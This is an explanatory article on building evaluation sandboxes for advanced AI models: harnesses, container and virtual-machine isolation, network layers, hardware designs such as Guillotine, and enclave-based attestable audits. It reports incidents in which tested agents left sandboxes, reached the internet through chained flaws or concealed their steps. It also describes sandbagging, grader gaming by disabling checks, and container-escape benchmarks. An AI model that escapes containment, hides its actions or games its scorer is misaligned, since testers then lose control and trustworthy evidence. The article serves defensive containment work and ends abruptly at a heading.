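# Sandboxed testing of advanced AI models: isolation, one-way monitoring, sealed logs and control over changes

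## What an evaluation sandbox is and what it keeps apart

An evaluation sandbox is a computing environment where an AI model can act while someone tests it, with limits on where its actions can reach and equipment that records them. AI developers and government institutes use sandboxes before a model's release, chiefly to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Such a test requires letting the model run commands, write programs and attack a machine. The sandbox provides a dummy machine as the target and keeps the effects from spreading beyond it.

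Tests of earlier language models hardly needed a sandbox. A tester sent a question, the model returned an answer, and a program or a person marked it. Sandboxes became necessary with agents, which are models that work through many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next.

### The parts of a test

In a cyber test, for example, an agent might have to break into a practice server and find a hidden string of text. The agent's model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produced, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The weights sit on an inference server, a computer with specialised chips that takes in text and computes the model's next output. The inference server outputs only text and does not itself open files or probe networks.

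A separate program, the harness, runs the test, passes messages to the model and carries out the actions the model requests in its text output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. A score therefore always reflects the model and its harness together. When discussing containment, both can be called the harness, since both stand between the model and the machines it acts on.

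Each request to act is a tool call, and the requested command runs in the sandbox. The practice server is the target system, usually a second machine inside the same boundary. A run is one attempt at one task, and testers do many runs because the same model behaves differently each time. The transcript records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results during a run. The scorer is the code or person that decides whether the run succeeded. A scorer can read the transcript or inspect the state of the machines afterwards, and the two methods may give different results. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the airline's database holds no reservation.

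### One tool call from end to end

Inspect is open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. It is a good example because several other testers use it. Suppose the model needs to see which files a folder contains. The inference server returns text that names a file-listing tool and the folder, and the harness reads this text and starts the tool's code. According to *Sandboxing*, AISI's documentation for this part of Inspect, that code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox. The tool then sends a single command to run inside a container, a walled-off group of processes on a shared machine. The output returns to the tool, the harness adds it to the transcript, and the model receives it as the next message.

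If the command fails in an expected way, such as for lack of permission, the harness reports the error to the model, which can try something else. An unexpected fault, such as a lost connection to the container, ends the run, and the error never reaches the model. When a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the last part without warning, so a transcript can be missing the beginning of the output.

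Commands go from the harness into the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes this as a security feature, because nothing starts inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. But trusted software has to read the results that come back, and AISI acknowledged in the same post that a sandboxed agent might one day use that return path to attack Inspect's own code.

Switching off the sandbox container's network leaves the evaluation process connected, so a web-search tool that runs in that process still works.

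Some designs have put the whole agent inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an early version of Cowork, a desktop product, in which the agent's control loop ran within a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. No outside process could then grant the agent an exception. But the product was useless whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. It judged that this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still enforced the file and network limits on any code the agent ran.

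### Why testers switch safeguards off

Publicly released models come with safeguards. They are trained to refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that watch a model's traffic, block others. If these safeguards stay on during a cyber test, a failure is hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to break in or a filter may have stopped it. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an incident in which models under test reached the internet explains that the company runs one cyber test, ExploitGym, without its production classifiers to estimate the most the model can do, and then designs safeguards to match. AISI does the same, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and can do so because developers give it special access. Such tests measure underlying capability. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the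 results are a poor guide to how the public version behaves.

Running a test without automatic checks removes a layer of protection. Anthropic says of its own products that training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while limits in its environment determine what it can reach. The company reports that one automatic check in its coding product catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions before they happen. Without such a check, the environment has to contain all of these actions instead of roughly a sixth of them, and in a cyber test the model's task is to attack something. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to leave its boundaries alone.

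### A definition in eight elements

The fullest definition comes from Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*. For these researchers at Fujitsu a sandbox is a controlled, instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They write it as a list of eight elements:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

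Their worked example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The last column below applies the same elements to the cyber test.

| Element | Meaning | Warehouse robot | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The robot's controller | The model, with the code that makes it an agent |
| E | Environment | A model warehouse, plus a real gripper on a contained load | The practice network and its target server |
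| B | Boundary | A separate network segment and a guarded work cell | Container or virtual machine walls, network rules |
| C | Inputs the tester can vary | Object positions, artificial delays | Tasks, instructions, planted weaknesses |
| M | Measurement | Force readings and command times | Recorders of commands and network traffic |
| I | Intervention | A relay that trips when contact exceeds the limit | Means to pause or end a run |
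| A | Preserved evidence | Traces, controller version, gripper calibration | Transcript, scores, exact software versions |
| R | Residual risk | Human contact, untried combinations of delays | Unknown flaws in the isolating software |

M and A are easy to confuse. M is the act of observing, and A is what remains for a reviewer to examine. Even with a complete set of force readings, a reviewer can conclude little about safe contact if the calibration file has been lost. R is unusual because it makes the list of uncontrolled risks part of the apparatus.

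The definition excludes any environment that lacks a meaningful boundary or a way of keeping evidence. Inspect's "local" setting keeps a transcript but has no boundary, because it runs commands on the tester's own machine under the tester's own account. AISI's documentation labels it "no sandbox". A locked-down machine is also excluded if nobody keeps its records. The test behind AISI's incident, which deliberately allowed internet access, still qualifies because virtual machines kept the agents off AISI's other systems. However, a tester who allows internet access can no longer claim that the test had no way to affect outsiders.

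Four other things have names or functions similar to those of an evaluation sandbox, including regulatory sandboxes and benchmarks. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets a company try a product on limited terms under supervision, as the EU's AI Act provides. It may involve no technical isolation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and can run inside a sandbox or on a laptop. Singh and colleagues hold that a conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. High benchmark scores on imitation websites therefore don't support the claim that an agent is safe with real accounts if nobody has tested the containment of those accounts.

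A staging server is a copy of a live service on which engineers rehearse a release. They trust the software they put there, unlike the software in a sandbox, and often give it working passwords. An air gap is the absence of any network connection to the outside. It is a severe form of B, because everything the test needs must be on the machine beforehand. A sandbox has no air gap, even with its own network off, if it receives commands from a harness that connects to a remote inference server.

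### Four separations

A sandbox is only part of a test facility. AISI's *Engineering Playbook* of June 2026 divides the facility into five layers, called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. These layers cover the sandbox, the channel to model providers and the researchers' own machines. A facility has to keep four pairs of things apart across these layers.

A sandbox must keep the agent apart from the outside world. Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task. Information about the outside world can also leak into the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff asked an agent to find out where it was running. The agent identified AISI from network settings and certificates, worked out an employee's full name from a username, and reconstructed a history of research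 projects from a list of over a thousand model names. An agent may behave differently if it knows it is being tested, and knowing the sandbox's layout gives it a better idea of what to attack. AISI adds that stripping the environment bare may not solve this, because an empty environment is also a clue.

A sandbox must also keep the model apart from the answers and the scorer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, found failures of both kinds in its own test logs. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer, for instance by finding a published walkthrough of a cyber challenge. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scorer without doing the task, for instance by disabling the checks in a coding test. NIST notes that agents that can run code are especially prone to this, because code gives them many ways to act that testers didn't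 foresee.

Runs must be kept separate, or a later attempt can benefit from an earlier one and the score no longer measures what the model did in a single attempt. Inspect therefore gives each task instance a fresh sandbox. By default, it also blocks containers from writing to folders on the host machine, since an agent that could write there could change the settings for future runs. Runs can also affect each other through outside websites. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic finding that some commercial websites turned agents' search queries into lasting public pages, which later runs could find.

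The sandbox must also keep the weights out of everyone's reach, including the agent's. Suppose the inference server and the sandbox machines share an administrator password. A contractor who needs the password to repair a sandbox could use it to copy the weights to a portable drive, even if all the model's tool calls stayed within bounds. The contractor would then have the model without the classifiers that ran beside it, and nobody could recall the copy. This separation is simplest when outside testers reach the model only through the developer's servers and never hold the weights file.

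### What the separations protect against

The most innocent threat is an accident, which better models cause less often. An agent might misread its situation and delete a shared folder, or fill a disk and make other work fail.

Capable models may more often pursue a task by means nobody authorised. Anthropic's engineers observe that these models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, including routes that no one thought to forbid. Such a model is only trying to complete its task, whereas a model working against its testers has some other aim, such as hiding an ability or disabling a monitor. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent may conceal its steps just to complete its task, as one reported by AISI did.

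The difference matters because a hostile model can defeat the test without crossing a boundary, for example by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Singh and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of failure. In a containment breach, harm gets out, and this is the only kind that stronger isolation helps with. In corruption of evidence, the apparatus or its record is wrong, and a developer may release a model on false assurance.

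The remaining threats are people. Insiders have legitimate access and can alter logs, leak data or report only the runs that suit them. An outside thief gets in through exposed services, stolen credentials or a supplier's compromised software, and may want the weights more than anything in the sandbox. Singh and colleagues also list another customer of the same cloud whose programs run on the same physical machine.

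The designers of early sandboxes mostly had accidents and conventional intruders in mind. When AISI published its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, it named agents accidentally damaging infrastructure as the main concern. It was already testing whether agents could escape, and had named the problem of a model that attacks its own sandbox nearly a year before its own incident, but defences against such a model were still being researched. AISI's current documentation warns more bluntly that a capable model may gain full administrative control inside its container. OpenAI built its controls to deal with uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what models did on the network, and weighed them against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. For the containers behind its chat service, Anthropic began with the ordinary problem of protecting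 its own infrastructure and keeping customers apart.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed incidents in which models acted beyond the scope their testers intended. OpenAI also reported one at Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests on OpenAI's models.

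## Layers of isolation: containers, virtual machines and networks

In AISI's file-listing example, the agent's command ran in a container. The tester could also have run it as an ordinary program, in a virtual machine or on a separate computer in a locked room. These options differ mainly in how much the agent's code shares with everything else, which matters because anything shared may offer a way out.

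Isolation depends most on the kernel, the core of an operating system, because code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. The kernel checks the request and carries it out.

A boundary's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim about the boundary to hold. For example, a mistake anywhere in that base can let an agent read another run's files when it is supposed to be unable to. The layers below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and testers often combine several.

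| Layer | What it separates | What the agent's code still shares | Trusted computing base | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One program's memory from another's | Kernel, network, the user account's files | Kernel, account permissions | Almost none |
| Container | A group of processes, with its own view of files and network | Kernel | Kernel, container software | Quick to start, but someone must build an image |
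| System-call filter | Programs from kernel functions they should not need | Kernel, through the permitted calls | Kernel, the filter's rules | Little speed, but some programs break |
| Substitute kernel | Most system calls from the host's kernel | Host kernel, through fewer calls | Substitute kernel, host kernel | Slower calls, some programs fail |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The agent's kernel from the host's | Processor, a few imitated devices | Virtual machine software, host kernel, processor | Reserved memory, slower start |
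| Full virtual machine | A complete imitated computer | Processor, many imitated devices | The same, with more code | More memory, longer start |
| Dedicated machine | All the hardware in one box | Network, remote administration | Firmware, network equipment, administrators' tools | Idle hardware, wiping between runs |
| Air-gapped site | Every outside network | People and storage devices that come and go | Staff, checks on what they carry | Everything must be on site beforehand |

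### From processes to separate sites

An ordinary process has private memory but can open any file its user account can open. Developers can confine it further with the kernel's own access rules. This approach is attractive because it is fast. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, because setting up a container adds too much overhead for Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds.

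Processes in a container can see only their own files, their own network connections and each other. The kernel maintains this view, and all containers on a machine normally share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all.

Containers also fail when they are carelessly configured. AISI reported in March 2026 that advanced models, when told to try, could reliably break out of containers that had common misconfigurations. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the paper on the same benchmark, advises developers to assume by default that Docker, a widely used container program, does not provide enough isolation on its own.

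Testers usually add a system-call filter to a container. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev) reports that a typical filter reduces the available system calls from about 340 to about 300. Those 300 still run directly on the shared kernel. Allowing far fewer calls would protect the kernel better, but it is hard to predict which ones an agent's tools will need.

gVisor, which Google develops, answers most system calls itself. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, so an attack written for the host's kernel meets different code. It also works on machines without support for virtualisation, which Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on clusters, gives as a reason to choose it. However, gVisor does not implement every system call, so it supports fewer programs than Docker, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall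 Limitation* (2025).

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called the virtual machine monitor supplies simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card, and the processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. An agent that takes over the kernel inside controls only that virtual machine. As *SideKernel* (2026) explains, the agent must also defeat the monitor to reach the host, so the monitor becomes a critical part of the trusted computing base. gVisor's documentation describes virtual machines as the gold standard of isolation, but with heavy overhead, because the host has to reserve resources for each one and start a full kernel.

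Lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs, emulate very few devices, which reduces overhead and the amount of code in the monitor. Amazon runs its cloud customers' code with a microVM monitor called Firecracker, which starts microVMs fast enough to give every job its own.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same Python workload on five sandbox products and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host's kernel. The container product made 62, gVisor 41, and the three microVM products 25, 13 and 8. This count measures how much of the host's kernel each product touches, which is only one factor in how hard it is to break out. The container also reported the same kernel version as the host, so any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger also applied inside the container, unless the host had been patched.

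The ranking also depends on how promptly the software is updated. Developers of the underlying isolation software generally had fixes ready when they announced a flaw, but products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. A microVM with a year-old virtual machine monitor may be a worse choice than a container on a fully updated host.

Stronger isolation also brings many small inconveniences. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, runs its tests on a platform built on Inspect. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, one type of microVM on that platform cannot run 32-bit programs, and the first start from a large image on a new machine can take minutes. A loop that started programs one after another reached about 35 starts a second on the most restricted network setting, compared with about 410 on the open one. The restricted setting is slower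 because each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start, not because of the virtual machine itself.

A full virtual machine can run an unmodified Windows server, which a cyber test may need as a target. It is not necessarily better isolated than a microVM, because each extra device it emulates adds code to the virtual machine monitor. If an agent defeats all the software layers on a dedicated machine, it still finds no one else's data there. But the machine is usually connected to a network, and administrators can usually log in remotely.

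An air-gapped site needs its own copy of the model weights, because the harness cannot call a remote inference server. Inspect has a setting for air-gapped machines that checks for prebuilt container images and stops before the first run if one is missing.

### Choosing a level with Inspect

AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact.

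Take two tests. A coding quiz asks the model for a function that sorts dates, and a scorer runs the function against hidden examples. A hacking exercise gives the model a command line and a server to break into. A tester could reasonably place them like this:

| Axis | Coding quiz | Hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Tight: the model has no tools and only returns text | Loose: a full command line and scanning software |
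| Host | Moderate: a container with a substitute kernel | Strict: separate virtual machines for agent and target |
| Network | None | A private network joining agent and target, with no way beyond it |

The exercise has to place few restrictions on the model's tools, because a model without tools cannot show whether it can break in. Host and network isolation have to compensate for that freedom. The quiz needs host isolation even though the model never issues a command, because the scorer runs code that the model wrote.

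A test in which the agent trains a small neural network is harder to isolate because it needs a graphics processor, which none of METR's stronger kinds of sandbox can provide. METR allows such a test to run in an ordinary container if the tester explicitly accepts this. If the test also runs untrusted code, METR advises either cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval of actions, or using dedicated machines.

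The Inspect toolkit came with three ways of running a sandbox. Docker Compose starts one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines, suits more complex simulated environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, and AISI intends it for high-risk tests. AISI has since added an option to run virtual machines on Amazon's cloud.

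Moving from Docker to Kubernetes does not by itself give a container its own kernel. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that someone has to request one by name. METR's "strict" level automatically selects a stronger kind of sandbox and blocks the test if the cluster cannot provide one, so a tester cannot get a weaker sandbox without noticing.

Inspect leaves some of this work to the tester. It checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but not that it has the latest security fixes. Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration switches the network off. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, including that setting, and AISI warns that Docker Compose allows outbound internet access by default.

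With any of these options, an agent's output might still attack the harness, a danger AISI acknowledged in 2025. Even a virtual machine lets that output through by design, so the harness is part of the trusted computing base however strong the sandbox is. Researchers have begun to test the harness as well. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which probes a safety-testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs model-written code.

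An agent would gain more from controlling the harness than from controlling its sandbox. In METR's system, the harness has open internet access and makes all the calls to the model, while the sandbox starts with no internet access and never holds the model's credentials. To limit the possible damage, METR gives the harness a short-lived token instead of the model provider's key, and the cluster's control software checks every new container against a list of permitted settings. Those checks apply even if code gets around the harness's own rules. However, METR acknowledges that a compromised harness could change its own network policies and storage requests.

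### Whether layers multiply

Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. Part of its appeal is arithmetic. Suppose that each of three layers has a probability of 0.01 of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now add a probability of 0.001 that a single event defeats all three at once:

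0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

The result is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth layer that the common cause also defeats would barely change the result, but halving the chance of the common cause would nearly halve it.

A shared kernel is the most obvious reason that layers of isolation can fail together. If one container runs inside another, a single kernel flaw can defeat both. Running a container inside a virtual machine is better, because an agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still get past the virtual machine monitor. Network rules can fail together with the container if the same kernel enforces them. METR avoids this for one type of microVM by enforcing the rules from outside, so an agent with full control inside the machine cannot loosen them.

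Layers can also share a credential. Many of OpenAI's research sandboxes used the same credential for an internal package service until OpenAI removed it from new workloads in July 2026. If layers come from one supplier, a single flaw or late update can weaken them all. If one administrator manages both the sandboxes and the firewall, a single mistake or stolen password can compromise both. OpenAI notes that gaps can also build up over days or weeks from several changes that seem unrelated.

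The layers' failures are also correlated because each depends on the agent's skill. If one model in ten has a 10 per cent chance of breaking through each layer, and the other nine have no chance, each layer fails 1 per cent of the time on average. But the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the layers failed independently. A tester who estimates each layer's failure rate from weaker models will miss this correlation.

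### Many runs

A small chance per run adds up over a large test. ExploitGym, the cyber test mentioned earlier, has 898 tasks, so eleven attempts at each make nearly 10,000 runs. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out in any one run, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the chance per run would have to be about one in a million.

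This formula treats runs as independent. That suits a failure that depends on what a particular agent happens to try, but not a flaw that is either present for the whole test or absent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has misconfigured the firewall, repeated runs don't raise that chance, but they do give agents 10,000 opportunities to find the hole if there is one. The formula can also underestimate the risk when agents can leave information for later runs, because one agent's partial discovery makes later agents more likely to succeed.

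### OpenAI's change of design

Until July 2026, OpenAI's research platform gave each run its own container and controlled network access separately. On 20 July, after learning that agents under test had reached the internet through a shared internal service, OpenAI required every workload on the platform to use a microVM and at first blocked all outbound traffic. In August it announced a broader redesign, based on the assumption that any workload, service or machine may be compromised.

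Under the new design, high-risk or untrusted model code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI enforces these limits with network gateways and independent firewalls, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.

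The second network layer is there in case an agent takes over the machine beneath its sandbox. The agent may then also control the network rules on that machine, but rules enforced elsewhere in the cluster would still apply. This protection is weaker if both layers share credentials or administrators, because a single compromise could then disable both.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the aim that one compromised workload or supporting service should not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. Engineers can check this without estimating probabilities by assuming that an attacker controls each component in turn and working out what the attacker could then reach. A design in which both network layers accept the same password would fail this check. A design that passes could still be vulnerable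 to an attack that uses several flaws in sequence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents carried out such an attack in July.

The requirement for stronger isolation also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, the danger AISI had identified in its own harness.

OpenAI first paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the workloads one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that the change had caused great cost and delays to its frontier research, and that a significant number of workloads were still paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work.

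## Isolation built into hardware

A virtual machine already depends on hardware, since the processor keeps the agent's memory separate from the host's. Hardware can enforce other boundaries too. Designers use it to protect the machine from the workload, meaning the software it runs, and to protect the workload from the machine's owner. People often confuse these two aims.

In a cyber test, the tester owns the machine and distrusts the agent. But when a developer sends its model weights to a computer run by a cloud company or a government institute, the developer worries that the owner's staff might copy the weights, even if the model behaves well.

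| | Protecting the machine from the workload | Protecting the workload from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The agent and any code it runs | Whoever administers or physically holds the machine |
| At risk | The host, other runs, outside systems | Weights, test questions, results |
| Main hardware | Privilege levels, memory checks on devices, separate processors | Memory encryption, keys inside the chip, attestation |
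| Remaining gap | The owner can read and change everything | The workload can attack anything it can connect to |

A chip that hides the weights from a cloud company's staff does nothing to limit where the agent's commands can connect.

### Protecting the machine from the agent

Processors run code at several privilege levels. On Arm chips, applications run at level 0, the kernel at level 1, the hypervisor, which controls virtual machines, at level 2, and a small piece of firmware at level 3 (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, *Airlock*, 2026). Code at one level cannot change the settings of a higher one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of self-spreading malicious agents, gives this as a reason not to rely on access rules inside the kernel, which operate at the same level as the workload.

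Privilege levels govern the processor, but devices such as network cards can copy data to and from memory without going through it. An agent that controlled a device could use it to read the host's memory. An input–output memory management unit, or IOMMU, prevents this by checking each access against a list of the memory that the device may use. Devices that the IOMMU cannot reliably separate form a single group and must be assigned to the same virtual machine. In the worm experiments, each graphics processor (GPU) was in its own group. Some of the virtual machines needed direct control of a GPU, which ruled out the microVMs the researchers had considered.

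GPUs and other AI accelerators are hard to isolate because each has its own memory and firmware. A large model also runs across many accelerators, which exchange data over fast direct links. This traffic can bypass the host's IOMMU, so the accelerators have to enforce some of the separation themselves.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, would require accelerators to encrypt these links. Each accelerator would also control which parts of its memory the host may read. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators fall short of this because their memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor. These requirements mainly serve the second aim, protecting weights from a compromised host. The draft has no measures specific to misaligned models, although Thiergart and colleagues expect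 defences against such models to overlap substantially with those in the draft.

Physical separation is simpler, because an agent cannot exploit a chip or cable that it does not share. The draft puts the weights on an isolated group of machines within one facility and runs AI agents' research experiments elsewhere. Hardware also caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the cap is one megabit per second:

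8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

Even if nobody noticed, a thief would need three months of uninterrupted transfer to copy the weights. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that researchers legitimately need. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided on a rate, or on whether the machines need a separate rack, room or building.

### The Guillotine proposal

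*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) applies physical separation inside a single machine. An ordinary processor core, one of several processing units on a chip, runs the hypervisor and the virtual machine in turn. Each leaves traces in the core's caches and other shared parts, and code running in one can sometimes use those traces to infer what the other was doing. Mickens and colleagues want to stop a hostile model from using them to learn how the hypervisor works.

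Guillotine therefore has two kinds of core. After start-up, model cores run only the model's code and hypervisor cores run only the supervisor. Each kind has its own memory and caches. No wiring connects the model cores to the supervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its leftover state or cut its power. The hypervisor core also locks the model core's memory settings so that the model cannot add new program code while running.

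The model cores cannot directly access any device. To send a network message, a model core writes a request into a small area of shared memory, then sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core pause its current work to handle the request. The hypervisor core checks the request, operates the network card itself, writes the result into the shared memory and sends an interrupt back. Hardware limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overload the hypervisor cores.

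Requests to GPUs also go through a hypervisor core, which may be the hardest part of the design to make practical. Models do most of their computing on GPUs, and the core would have to handle every job. Mickens and colleagues forbid the usual shortcut of giving the workload direct control of a device, because the supervisor could then no longer monitor how the device is used. They also want formal proofs of the supervisor's code, because it has to read requests from a potentially hostile model, much as Inspect has to read the output of a sandboxed agent.

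A control console with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores can move the system through six levels of isolation. The model keeps running in the first two, "standard" and "probation", but probation adds tighter limits or extra logging. "Severed" closes all the model's connections but leaves the cores on so staff can examine them. "Offline" turns everything off and physically disconnects the network and power cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so someone must replace them before the model can run again, and "immolation" destroys the whole installation by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. None of these levels can recall data that has already left the building. The system goes offline automatically if the console and the hypervisor cores stop receiving each other's regular signals. Five of seven administrators must agree to loosen isolation, but three can tighten it.

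Mickens and colleagues published Guillotine as a design, with no chip, prototype or measurements. Researchers had already built cloud systems that give each customer exclusive cores, but Guillotine's separate memory and control wiring would need new chips. Guillotine is designed to contain the program that computes the model's outputs, but in the cyber test described earlier, the agent's commands run on a different machine, the sandbox. A tester would need the same division of cores there.

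*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes placing the supervisor beside each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and everything else, inside a tamper-proof case, and have access to all data and instructions going in or out. It could restrict what the chip does, but its main purpose is to let the chip's user prove to others what the chip has been doing.

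### Enclaves and attestation

Some processors already offer a limited form of such proof. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer whose memory and running state the processor shields from all other software, including the host's kernel and hypervisor. The first enclaves protected a single program, but newer kinds, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read.

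According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, a user still has to trust AMD, its firmware, the cryptography and whoever physically holds the machine, but no longer has to trust the rest of the cloud company's software.

A remote user needs evidence that the enclave is real and contains the right software. Attestation supplies it in four steps:

1. **Measure.** As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of its initial software and settings. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one.
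2. **Sign.** The hardware signs the hash with a secret key. The signed report can also carry a fresh random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old report, and a public encryption key that the enclave has just created.
3. **Compare.** The user checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and the hash against a value agreed beforehand.
4. **Release the keys.** If both are right, the user encrypts the secrets, or the keys to them, so that only this enclave can open them.

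A report can be written as A = (d, m, σ), where m is the measurement, d is any additional data, such as the enclave's public key, and σ is the signature over both. A developer could encrypt its weights, send them to a cloud company and withhold the key until it had checked A. The third step is only as reliable as the agreed value. If the enclave's source code and build instructions are public, outsiders can rebuild the software and check that it gives the same hash.

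An enclave on the main processor does not automatically cover the accelerators. Nvidia introduced enclaves for its GPUs with the Hopper generation. Intel points out that these GPU enclaves are independent of the processor's own, so a user needs evidence from two attestation services. Intel and Nvidia have worked to combine the two services. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, found Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so users have to take much of it on trust.

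### Proving a test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to solve a problem in outside testing. The developer does not want to give the auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to give the developer the test questions because the developer could train the model on them.

Both parties send their secrets to an enclave instead. It starts from published software and issues an attestation, which both of them check. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox of its own, so that code from either party cannot interfere with the enclave's record. It produces a single overall result, R, and a second attestation that binds three things together:

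(hash of the model, hash of the test code and questions) → R

This goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users from an enclave, the enclave checks that the weights have the same hash. It can also attest to each answer. A stricter design could block a test from starting until both parties approve it.

The attestation proves that this code, with these questions, produced this result from these weights. A developer therefore cannot submit a safer model for testing and release another under the same certificate, and nobody can edit the score. But the questions may have been poor, or the model may have deliberately performed badly. A missing result proves nothing, because the protocol does not prevent someone from blocking the connection.

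Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which cannot use a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to save memory. The table compares this setup with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a GPU. A token is a word or part of a word. Accuracy was measured on a general-knowledge test.

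| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cores without an enclave. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10 per cent. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

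The prototype is far too slow for long agent tests. Generating a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU. The enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but someone still has to judge whether the compressed model's score is a fair guide to the full model's.

### A badly configured sandbox in a genuine enclave

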